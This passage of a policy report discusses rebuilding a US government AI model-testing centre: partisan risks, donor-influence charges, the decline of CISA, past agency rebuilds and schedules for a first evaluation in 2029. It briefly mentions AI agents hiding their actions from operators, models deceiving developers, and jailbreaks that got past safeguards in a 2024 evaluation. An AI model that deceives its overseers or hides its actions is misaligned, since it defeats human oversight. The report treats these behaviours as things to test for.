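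The most specific charge is about how people funded this way entered the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records showing that Buchanan worked at the White House on loan from Georgetown University under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. His research centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

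In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies that such appointments let AI companies influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that a donor may simply support people who already agree with him. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

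Critics have made similar complaints about the Horizon Institute, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Yet the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that Horizon had placed fellows with both Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. These placements make it less likely that Horizon is working for one party, but critics can still worry that one donor has too much influence over both.

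The charges matter because borrowing staff and funding outside experts are two of the fastest ways to rebuild the Center. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it supports. An opponent could quote him as proof of a plan to take over the regulator. A new administration that borrowed testers in 2029 could reduce the suspicion by publishing who had paid them and which companies they were not allowed to test.

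### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of political committees spent money on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), backs candidates who want light AI regulation. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it raised about $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the Democratic state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

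Public First Action, led by former members of Congress from both parties, supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Its early advertisements supported two Republicans, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts.

Since both networks support candidates from each party, they are divided by regulation rather than by party. This should help keep AI safety from becoming a purely Democratic cause. But the contest also ties AI safety to a commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a former tester's new employer is close to Anthropic, readers may take the tester's report on an OpenAI model as an attack by the other side.

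### Whether voters and Congress are divided

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Fifty percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited.

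In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked more directly about policy. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans chose to keep the rules.

Pew found a larger gap that year when it asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. This was probably partly because Republicans were in power, so the gap could reverse under a Democratic president. None of these questions mentioned the Center or government testing. They were also asked before the Pentagon dispute and the 2026 campaign, either of which may have pushed the parties apart.

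More recent evidence comes from Congress, where the Republicans Jay Obernolte, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn are among the sponsors of the bills to write the Center into law. Ted Budd's letter of June 2026, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), shows what appeals to such Republicans. He based his case on security and competition with China, and hardly used AI safety terms. He warned, for example, that hostile states could tamper with AI training data.

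Politicians disagree much more about Anthropic and state regulation than about whether the government should test models. Hostility to Anthropic also has limits, since Trump signed the September accord with the company five months after Burns's removal. But a White House official may judge a tester by their former employer before anyone in Congress hears about the appointment.

### How the federal cybersecurity agency lost Republican support

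CISA started with support from both parties. Trump signed the law that created it in November 2018, and most of its work was protecting computer networks and infrastructure.

During the 2020 election, CISA ran a website correcting false rumours about voting. Its staff also forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. CISA maintained that the companies decided for themselves what to remove, but many Republicans regarded the forwarding as government censorship. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit that made this complaint among others, because the plaintiffs had not shown they had a right to sue. It did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

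CISA as a whole lost much of its Republican support over one small, disputed programme. In September 2023 more than 100 House Republicans voted to cut its budget by a quarter, though the proposal failed. In 2025 the administration cited censorship when it asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $491 million. CISA also lost many of its staff that year.

Like CISA's network protection, the Center's tests for cyber and biological weapons have an aim that few politicians object to. Tests of a model's political views would be closer to CISA's work on rumours. Members of both parties may accept a study of Chinese propaganda, but if the White House asked the Center to judge American models for political bias, the Center's other work would be at risk. Staff who want the Center to last should try to have a separate body do such tests.

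### Ways to avoid the label

A former tester who joined RAND or a nonprofit evaluator would be less likely to give AI safety a party label than one who joined a think tank preparing for one candidate. Organisations that already have a party label will find it hard to lose. Anthropic has hired Republicans, employed the Trump-linked lobbying firm Ballard Partners and given $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. But hiring Republicans in 2025 did not protect Burns, and in June a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had still not learned to "appreciate the ideological differences".

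Testers can also stay out of campaigns. Federal law restricts officials' political activity, but they can work for a super PAC after they resign. Someone who hopes to return under either party would be wise to avoid that work, and to offer the same briefing to Obernolte, a Republican, as to Trahan, a Democrat. Publicly attacking the president carries an extra risk for anyone with a security clearance, since Trump has revoked some critics' clearances.

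Work on security probably does most to keep Republican support. Budd, Obernolte and the White House all want to know how American models compare with Chinese ones and what they can do in a cyberattack. But a team that focuses on security might drop useful tests that nobody in power wants, such as those of whether American models deceive their developers. It can partly avoid this by describing such tests as security work where that is accurate. For example, an AI agent that hides its actions from its operator is a security problem in any government network.

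### The cost of staying quiet

Some campaigners think this kind of caution does more harm than a party label. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that many effective altruist organisations would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with insiders, according to a comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*. If she is right, the people who know most about the risks are leaving the public argument to companies and politicians with other interests.

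A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy makes the opposite case in his forum posts, *lukeprog's quick takes*. He credits most concrete progress, including government testing institutes and export controls on chips, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. He concedes that public argument may be necessary but calls it "far from sufficient". He has an interest in this view because he works for the kind of funder Elmore criticises.

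Testers who want to return to the Center can publish their methods and results, testify when either party asks, and leave campaigning to people who don't plan to return. If testers kept their findings quiet, officials and voters would lack the evidence they need to decide whether a model is safe.

Even this restraint will not always protect them. Chris Krebs was fired from CISA after answering a factual question about election security, which was part of his job. A tester who reported that a favoured company's model was dangerous could also be fired, even without endorsing a candidate.

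## How fast governments have rebuilt technical teams after deep cuts

A president who takes office in January 2029 and wants frontier models tested may find that the Center has a working team, a few testers without a leader, or no staff. Other agencies have had to rebuild from similar positions. In the best-documented case, an agency had nearly regained its old size after two years, but two-thirds of its staff were new.

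### The longest chain of steps

Restoration time runs until the team completes its first evaluation that officials can use in a decision. Before then, the new government has to find money and a director, hire testers, get clearances for those who need them, reach agreements with AI companies and run the evaluation. Some steps have to wait for others, as when an agency can't request a clearance for a tester it hasn't chosen. Other steps can overlap, so the agency's lawyers can negotiate with companies while its managers interview candidates.

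Steps that run side by side do not add up, so restoration time depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Project managers call this chain the critical path. For the Center, a simple version is:

Restoration time = A + max(H + R, G) + E

A is the time to secure money, authority and a director. H is the time to hire the first testers, and R is the time to get them ready, which means getting clearances or preparing tests, whichever takes longer. G is the time to reach agreements with companies, and E is the time to run the evaluation and report it. "Max" means the larger of the two figures in brackets.

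Suppose A takes one month, H three, R five, G six and E two. The steps add up to 17 months, but the first evaluation arrives after 11, because the companies sign while the new testers are still waiting for clearances. Cutting the negotiations (G) from six months to three would therefore save no time.

### Starting from nothing in 2023

The AI Safety Institute began with no director, testers or company agreements. These are the main dates up to its first joint evaluation with Britain's AISI.

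| Step | Date | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department announces the institute | 1 November 2023 | 0 |
| It names Elizabeth Kelly as director | 7 February 2024 | 98 |
| The US and Britain agree to develop tests together | 1 April 2024 | 152 |
| The department names five more leaders, including Paul Christiano | 16 April 2024 | 167 |
| The institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | 29 August 2024 | 302 |
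| Anthropic releases the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both institutes have tested | 22 October 2024 | 356 |
| The institutes publish their results | 19 November 2024 | 384 |

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Anthropic received the findings before the release. The institute therefore produced its first usable evaluation in just under a year.

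Most of that year had passed, and Kelly had been director for nearly seven months, when the two companies signed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). Nobody has said publicly how much of that time was spent negotiating and how much was spent waiting for staff. Meanwhile, the institute wrote draft guidance for developers, which the Commerce Department published in July. Once it had the agreements, the institute took at most 54 days to test the model.

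The evaluation was fairly simple. The American testers gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 32.5 percent of them, slightly fewer than the best older model in the comparison. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, it mostly scored well below human experts, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software. Publicly known jailbreaks usually got past its safeguards. NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

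A new team can save time by starting with public tests, as the Americans did, because private ones take longer to write. The British testers, who had started about six months earlier, had 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which were private.

Britain announced its taskforce on 24 April 2023, with £100 million in funding, and in June appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. When he arrived, the responsible department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. In early November the taskforce demonstrated the risks of existing models at the Bletchley Park summit, and the government then turned it into AISI. AISI published its first test results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024.

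AISI also tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, about 14 months after the taskforce was announced. It may have tested other unreleased models earlier without saying so. Still, Britain doesn't seem to have reached pre-release testing any faster than the American institute, despite having more than ten times its initial budget.

MeriTalk reported that Britain passed its results on that model to the American institute. American officials therefore had another government's evaluation about four months before they had their own. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the two governments' agreement to cooperate followed from commitments made at the Bletchley summit. A new administration could ask for similar help in 2029, but it might not want to restrict an American company's model based on a foreign government's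 tests.

### The Economic Research Service

In June 2019 the Agriculture Department announced that it would move most of the Economic Research Service, which studies farming, food and rural life, from Washington to Kansas City. Staff had about four months to decide whether to go. The table uses figures for permanent full-time staff from GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022).

| End of fiscal year | All staff | Staff with more than two years at the service | Economists |
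|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 165 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 131 |
| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 129 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 168 |

Two years after the move, the service had 90 percent as many staff as in 2018 and slightly more economists. But it had only 36 percent as many people with more than two years' service. By June 2022 it had 285 staff, more than before the move.

The experience figures overstate the loss of skill. Nobody hired after the move could have had more than two years' service by September 2021, and GAO did not count experience gained elsewhere. A new economist might have spent ten years studying farm prices at a university, but would still have had to learn how the service collected its data and checked its reports.

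The service's output recovered about as fast as its headcount. It published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, but in 2021 it published about as many research reports as before the decline. GAO counted the reports but did not judge their quality. The number of outlook reports never declined, because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. A legal duty to evaluate models might protect the Center's testing in the same way, though its staff might drop whatever the law didn't mention.

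The loss of managers slowed the recovery. Their number fell from 32 to 20 in two years, and officials told GAO that too few remained to make hiring decisions. To cope, the department also rehired retired staff, who worked from home or in Washington (Government Executive, 2022).

The department moved the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants, at the same time. Its eight-person budget team, about the size of one of the Center's specialist groups, lost seven members within a year. The agency hired seven replacements between September 2019 and March 2020 and borrowed five people from another part of the department. It still paid one group of grants about two months late, but was paying them on time again by the following year. Budget work follows written rules more closely than model testing does, so a testing team would probably need longer to recover.

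### The Bureau of Land Management

The Interior Department announced a similar move in July 2019 for the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages 245 million acres of public land. Of the 176 people told to relocate, 41 agreed, according to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021). Vacant headquarters posts rose from 121 to 326 by March 2020, then fell to 142 by May 2021.

Casey Hammond, a former Interior Department official, told E&E News in *Black, Asian employees hit hard by Trump's BLM HQ move* that the Bureau of Land Management was "basically back to the same level of vacancies". But its headquarters staff was 18 percent smaller than before the move. The bureau had abolished some posts and given others to its state offices, which lowers the vacancy count without hiring anyone. For a testing office, the number of people able to run an evaluation is a better measure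 of recovery than the number of vacancies.

The bureau filled many gaps by temporarily reassigning people from its state offices. Some of the 13 long-serving managers GAO interviewed said this had helped, but almost all said that relying on it so heavily had harmed their offices. One said state offices lost capacity when their staff went to headquarters. The Center could have the same problem if it borrowed testers from the NSA or the national laboratories.

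Several managers said people had left too quickly to pass on what they knew, and in some cases there were no written instructions. One office avoided much of this loss by keeping good records, running training events and asking the state offices for help.

Recovery was slow under the new administration. President Biden took office in January 2021, but hiring restrictions at the bureau lasted until June, and the department did not announce that the headquarters would return to Washington until 17 September, nearly eight months into his term. Even a government that wants to restore an office may be slow to take the first step if other things seem more urgent.

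### Nuclear weapons staff and CIA officers

The fastest reversal took about a day. On 13 February 2025 the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, dismissed recently hired or promoted staff, more than 300 of them according to news reports and fewer than 50 according to the Energy Department. The next day the agency's acting head cancelled all but 28 of the dismissals. Managers then struggled to reach some of the people they wanted back, because the agency had cut off those employees' work email.

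Those staff had not yet found other jobs, and their skills and clearances were still current, so the government could undo most of the damage by telling them to come back to work. Doing so after a year would have been much harder. A departing tester can make a quick recall easier by leaving a private email address with colleagues.

The CIA took much longer to recover from its cuts. It hired very few people after the Cold War, and only 25 trainees became officers in its clandestine service in 1995, according to the 9/11 Commission. The CIA won support for a long-term rebuilding plan in 1998. In April 2004 its director, George Tenet, told the commission that it would take five more years to build the clandestine service the country needed, which would be about 11 years after the plan won support.

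Part of the reason is that each recruit needs five to seven years of training, language study and experience. A software engineer can learn to test AI models much faster than a recruit can learn to run spies in a foreign language. But the years without hiring also left the CIA short of mid-career officers later. If the Center hired nobody in 2027 and 2028, it would likewise be short of experienced staff to train newcomers in the early 2030s.

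### The cybersecurity agency

CISA is the most recent case, and the administration that cut it is now trying to rebuild it. The agency had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and later reported 2,389, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. By June 2025 it had lost more than a dozen senior leaders (Federal News Network, 2025, *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*). It also dismissed members of its red teams, who break into networks to find weaknesses before real attackers do (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Their work is similar to the Center's cyber testing.

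On 9 June 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced a drive to hire 329 people, with about 180 offers due that month. Three months later, at least 250 people had tentative offers but were waiting for clearances and other final steps, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. On 25 November the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people to critical posts and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, which also reported that ordinary hiring limits no longer applied to the agency.

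CISA therefore took up to five and a half months to bring in its first 200 people, in a field where it could make offers quickly. Some may have entered the hiring process before June, so the typical wait could have been longer.

The administration's plans also conflicted. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA needed about 600 recruits and that hiring them would take 12 months or more after the Senate confirmed a director. The Record reported that he did not expect the main hiring effort to begin before the confirmation. Yet the administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate about 867 posts, so applicants might reasonably wonder how long their jobs would last. The nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, would not promise to ask for more staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

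The hiring figures don't show whether CISA has recovered the skills it lost. Five Democratic lawmakers asked GAO in August to study the cuts, writing that "little is known" about their effects or about CISA's plans to replace those skills, as ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reported. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has warned that former staff will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed them out, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

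### Faster ways to hire

In ordinary federal hiring, an agency advertises a post, ranks the applicants and gives managers a list to choose from. OPM's target is to finish all of this in 80 days. GAO took about 103 days on average to fill its critical posts in fiscal year 2024, according to a note published with DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026). A new director could shorten the process in several ways.

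Direct hiring lets an agency skip the ranking stage when it faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency still has to advertise the post and check the recruit's background. A director who already knows of a good candidate could plausibly make an offer within a few weeks. OPM can put an end date on direct-hire authorities, so a transition team should check which ones will still be in force in 2029.

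Besides using NIST's special authority for critical technical experts, the Commerce Department could ask OPM for "critical position pay", which allows salaries of about $250,000 for up to 800 posts across the government. The request adds paperwork, but it may still save time if the first-choice candidate would otherwise refuse the job.

Some former officials can return without competing against the public, through a process the government calls reinstatement. People who have completed three years of qualifying service can usually do this at any time. Those with less service generally have three years from the day they leave. A tester who joined the AI Safety Institute in the summer of 2024 and left in December 2026 could use this route only until December 2029, while one who stayed until the summer of 2027 could use it indefinitely. Staff in temporary posts, or in posts outside the ordinary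 competitive system, usually don't qualify, so testers should check their appointment papers before they resign.

An agency can also rehire retired staff, as the Agriculture Department did. It normally deducts their pension from their salary unless it obtains a waiver. Rehiring retirees is less useful to the Center, because few people who test AI models are old enough to have retired from the government.

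An agency can appoint an expert or consultant for up to a year, or for occasional work on no more than 130 days a year. A former tester could spend two days a week training newcomers while keeping another job, if conflict-of-interest rules allowed it.

A university or nonprofit could also lend the Center a tester under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The tester must normally have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, so someone starting at the Center on inauguration day would need to have joined the lender by 22 October 2028, before the election. If the lender is a nonprofit, the agency must also certify that it qualifies. Nobody appears to publish average times for arranging these loans, but the parties could probably arrange one in about six weeks if they had already prepared the papers.

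### Two schedules from 20 January 2029

In the first schedule, the Center still has at least six experienced testers and its agreements with AI companies. In the second, it has no testers and the agreements have lapsed. In both, the transition team has already chosen a director, NIST can pay for the first months from its laboratory budget, and the evaluation is unclassified. All dates are in 2029.

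| Step | With a core team | With no team | Where the duration comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the director and give instructions | 14 days, to 3 February | 14 days, to 3 February | Assumed |
| Hire the first testers | Not needed | 103 days, to 17 May | GAO's average for critical posts |
| Prepare tests | Already done | 60 days, to 16 July | Assumed |
| Reach or confirm company agreements | 28 days, to 3 March | 120 days, to 3 June | Assumed |
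| Run the evaluation and report it | 54 days, to 26 April | 54 days, to 8 September | The longest the first joint evaluation could have taken after the 2024 agreements |
| Total | 96 days | 231 days | |

With no team, the agreements would be ready on 3 June but the testers not until 16 July. Hiring and preparation would therefore determine the date of the first evaluation, and faster negotiations would not bring it forward. With a core team, the new government would have its first evaluation about four and a half months earlier.

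That advantage depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes them one or two at a time.

| Situation | Days | First evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Core team, as above | 96 | 26 April |
| Core team that needs 60 days to update its tests | 128 | 28 May |
| Core team, with the director appointed after 98 days, as in 2024 | 180 | 19 July |
| No team, as above | 231 | 8 September |
| No team, but testers borrowed within 42 days | 188 | 27 July |
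| No team, but borrowed testers bring their own tests and companies agree within 28 days | 110 | 10 May |
| No team, and new testers need Top Secret clearances | 317 | 3 December |

Borrowing testers would save 61 days of hiring but bring the first evaluation forward by only 43 days, because the agreements with the companies would then take the longest. To gain the full benefit, the new government would also have to negotiate those agreements quickly. It would have a good chance of doing so if the borrowed testers had already worked inside the companies. The first evaluation could then come only two weeks later than it would with a surviving core.

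A slow appointment could also cause a long delay. If the new administration took as long to name a director as the Commerce Department did in 2024, a core team would finish in mid-July, only eight days before borrowed testers whose director was appointed in two weeks. The core team could run tests while it waited for a director, but there might be nobody with the authority to take its findings to the White House.

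Clearances change the order of the steps, because a core team with current clearances could start at once, while new testers would have to wait until October if a Top Secret clearance took the projected 146 days.

These schedules cover only the time to a first evaluation. Newcomers hired in May 2029 would not have two years' experience at the Center until May 2031, more than halfway through the president's term. If six experienced testers had stayed, each could train one newcomer in the first year.
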